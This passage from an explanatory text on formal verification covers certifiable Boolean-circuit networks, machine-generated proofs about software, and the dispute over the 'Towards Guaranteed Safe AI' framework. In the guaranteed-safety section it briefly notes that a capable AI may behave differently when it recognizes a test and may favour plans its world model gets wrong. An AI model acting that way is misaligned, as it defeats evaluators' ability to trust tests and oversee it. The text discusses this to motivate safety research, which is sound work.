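Another option is to train a network that is a Boolean circuit from the start. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) presents a design in which each unit applies one of the 16 possible two-input gates to a pair of inputs. Training adjusts the probabilities of selecting each gate and input, and any draw from those probabilities gives a valid circuit. The paper also proves that, with enough units, the design can represent any Boolean function. Ordinary networks reached similar accuracy on the paper's truth-table tasks, but only 10% to 20% of their hidden units behaved like true-or-false values.

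*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) works in the opposite order. Its program learns a circuit from examples, then converts it exactly into an ordinary neural network. For instance, an AND gate becomes max(0, a + b − 1), and the tiny network in the verifier example computes exclusive OR when its inputs are bits. To learn the circuit, the program picks the few variables that matter most, fits a small formula to them, and then fits further formulas to the remaining errors. In experiments, it did better than conventionally trained networks in several settings with little data and worse in others.

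In both cases the certificate covers the form of the network, not whether it learned the right function. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove a bound on the error rate under certain conditions, but the bound is statistical, and halving it takes about four times as many examples. The circuits also aren't automatically decomposable or deterministic, so an auditor who wants counts has to compile them like any other circuit. The auditor does gain an exact starting point, with no rounding step between the formula and the deployed network.

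### Machine-written proofs about software

Proofs about ordinary software can cover far larger systems, because they don't have to check cases one by one. Suppose a program copies a message into a 256-byte space in memory, one byte at a time. We can prove that it never writes past the end by showing that the count of written bytes starts at or below 256 and that no step can push it above 256. These two short checks cover messages of every length. Such a proof is compatible with Turing's result, which only rules out a method that works for all programs.

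Finding such arguments used to take experts years. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A small checker confirms them, so nobody has to read them.

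Other groups have had similar results. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), an automated system produced more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program as it runs on x86 processors, the type most servers use.

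These methods suit the software around a neural network, though they don't make its weights easier to understand. An operator could prove that a gateway checks every call, or that a policy engine permits exactly the calls that satisfy a formula. The second proof is the encoding lemma that a certified count requires, and writing one by hand has been a serious obstacle.

As proofs become easier to produce, the choice of what to prove matters more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formal verification" to mean very different things.

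### The dispute over guaranteed safety

The 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes a framework for giving guarantees of this kind for advanced AI as a whole. The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The water-tank shield is a small version of this framework. Its world model is the range of possible flows, its specification is a safe water level, and its algorithm computes which valve settings are sure to keep the level safe.

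The best argument for this approach is that tests can't support the confidence that dangerous systems require. Tests miss rare failures, and a capable AI may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Society already expects explicit safety targets for aircraft and nuclear plants. A proof also doesn't require trust in whoever wrote it, so a powerful but untrusted AI could do most of the work. This last point looked speculative in 2024, but the software proofs of 2026 make it much more plausible, at least for the verifier.

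Critics mostly accept that the proofs may become available, and attack the other two components. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will cover, at best, rough approximations of its behavior over short periods. Nobody has a model of human biology or politics precise enough to prove that a new molecule or a piece of advice will do no harm, and "harm" is hard to define mathematically. A small gap in the model can cancel most of the guarantee. Suppose a proof limits the risk of disaster to one in a billion if the world model is right, but there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof then limits the overall risk to only about 2%. A capable AI that searches for the best plan the model allows might also tend to choose plans that the model gets wrong.

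Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be precise as long as it is cautious. The tank's model only gives a maximum flow rather than predicting the actual flow. A model can include several competing theories, with safety required under all the plausible ones, and a monitor can switch the AI to a safe fallback when events contradict the predictions. The specification can also cover only particular disasters rather than everything people value.

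Critics reply that a model that accounts for everything people might do with a piece of advice would rule out nearly all advice, and that a fallback comes too late if the harm is already irreversible. Both sides can be right about different systems. The approach is convincing for a valve, a power grid or a gateway, where engineers can measure the inputs and limit the outputs. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody has yet produced a world model cautious enough to trust and permissive enough to leave the assistant useful.
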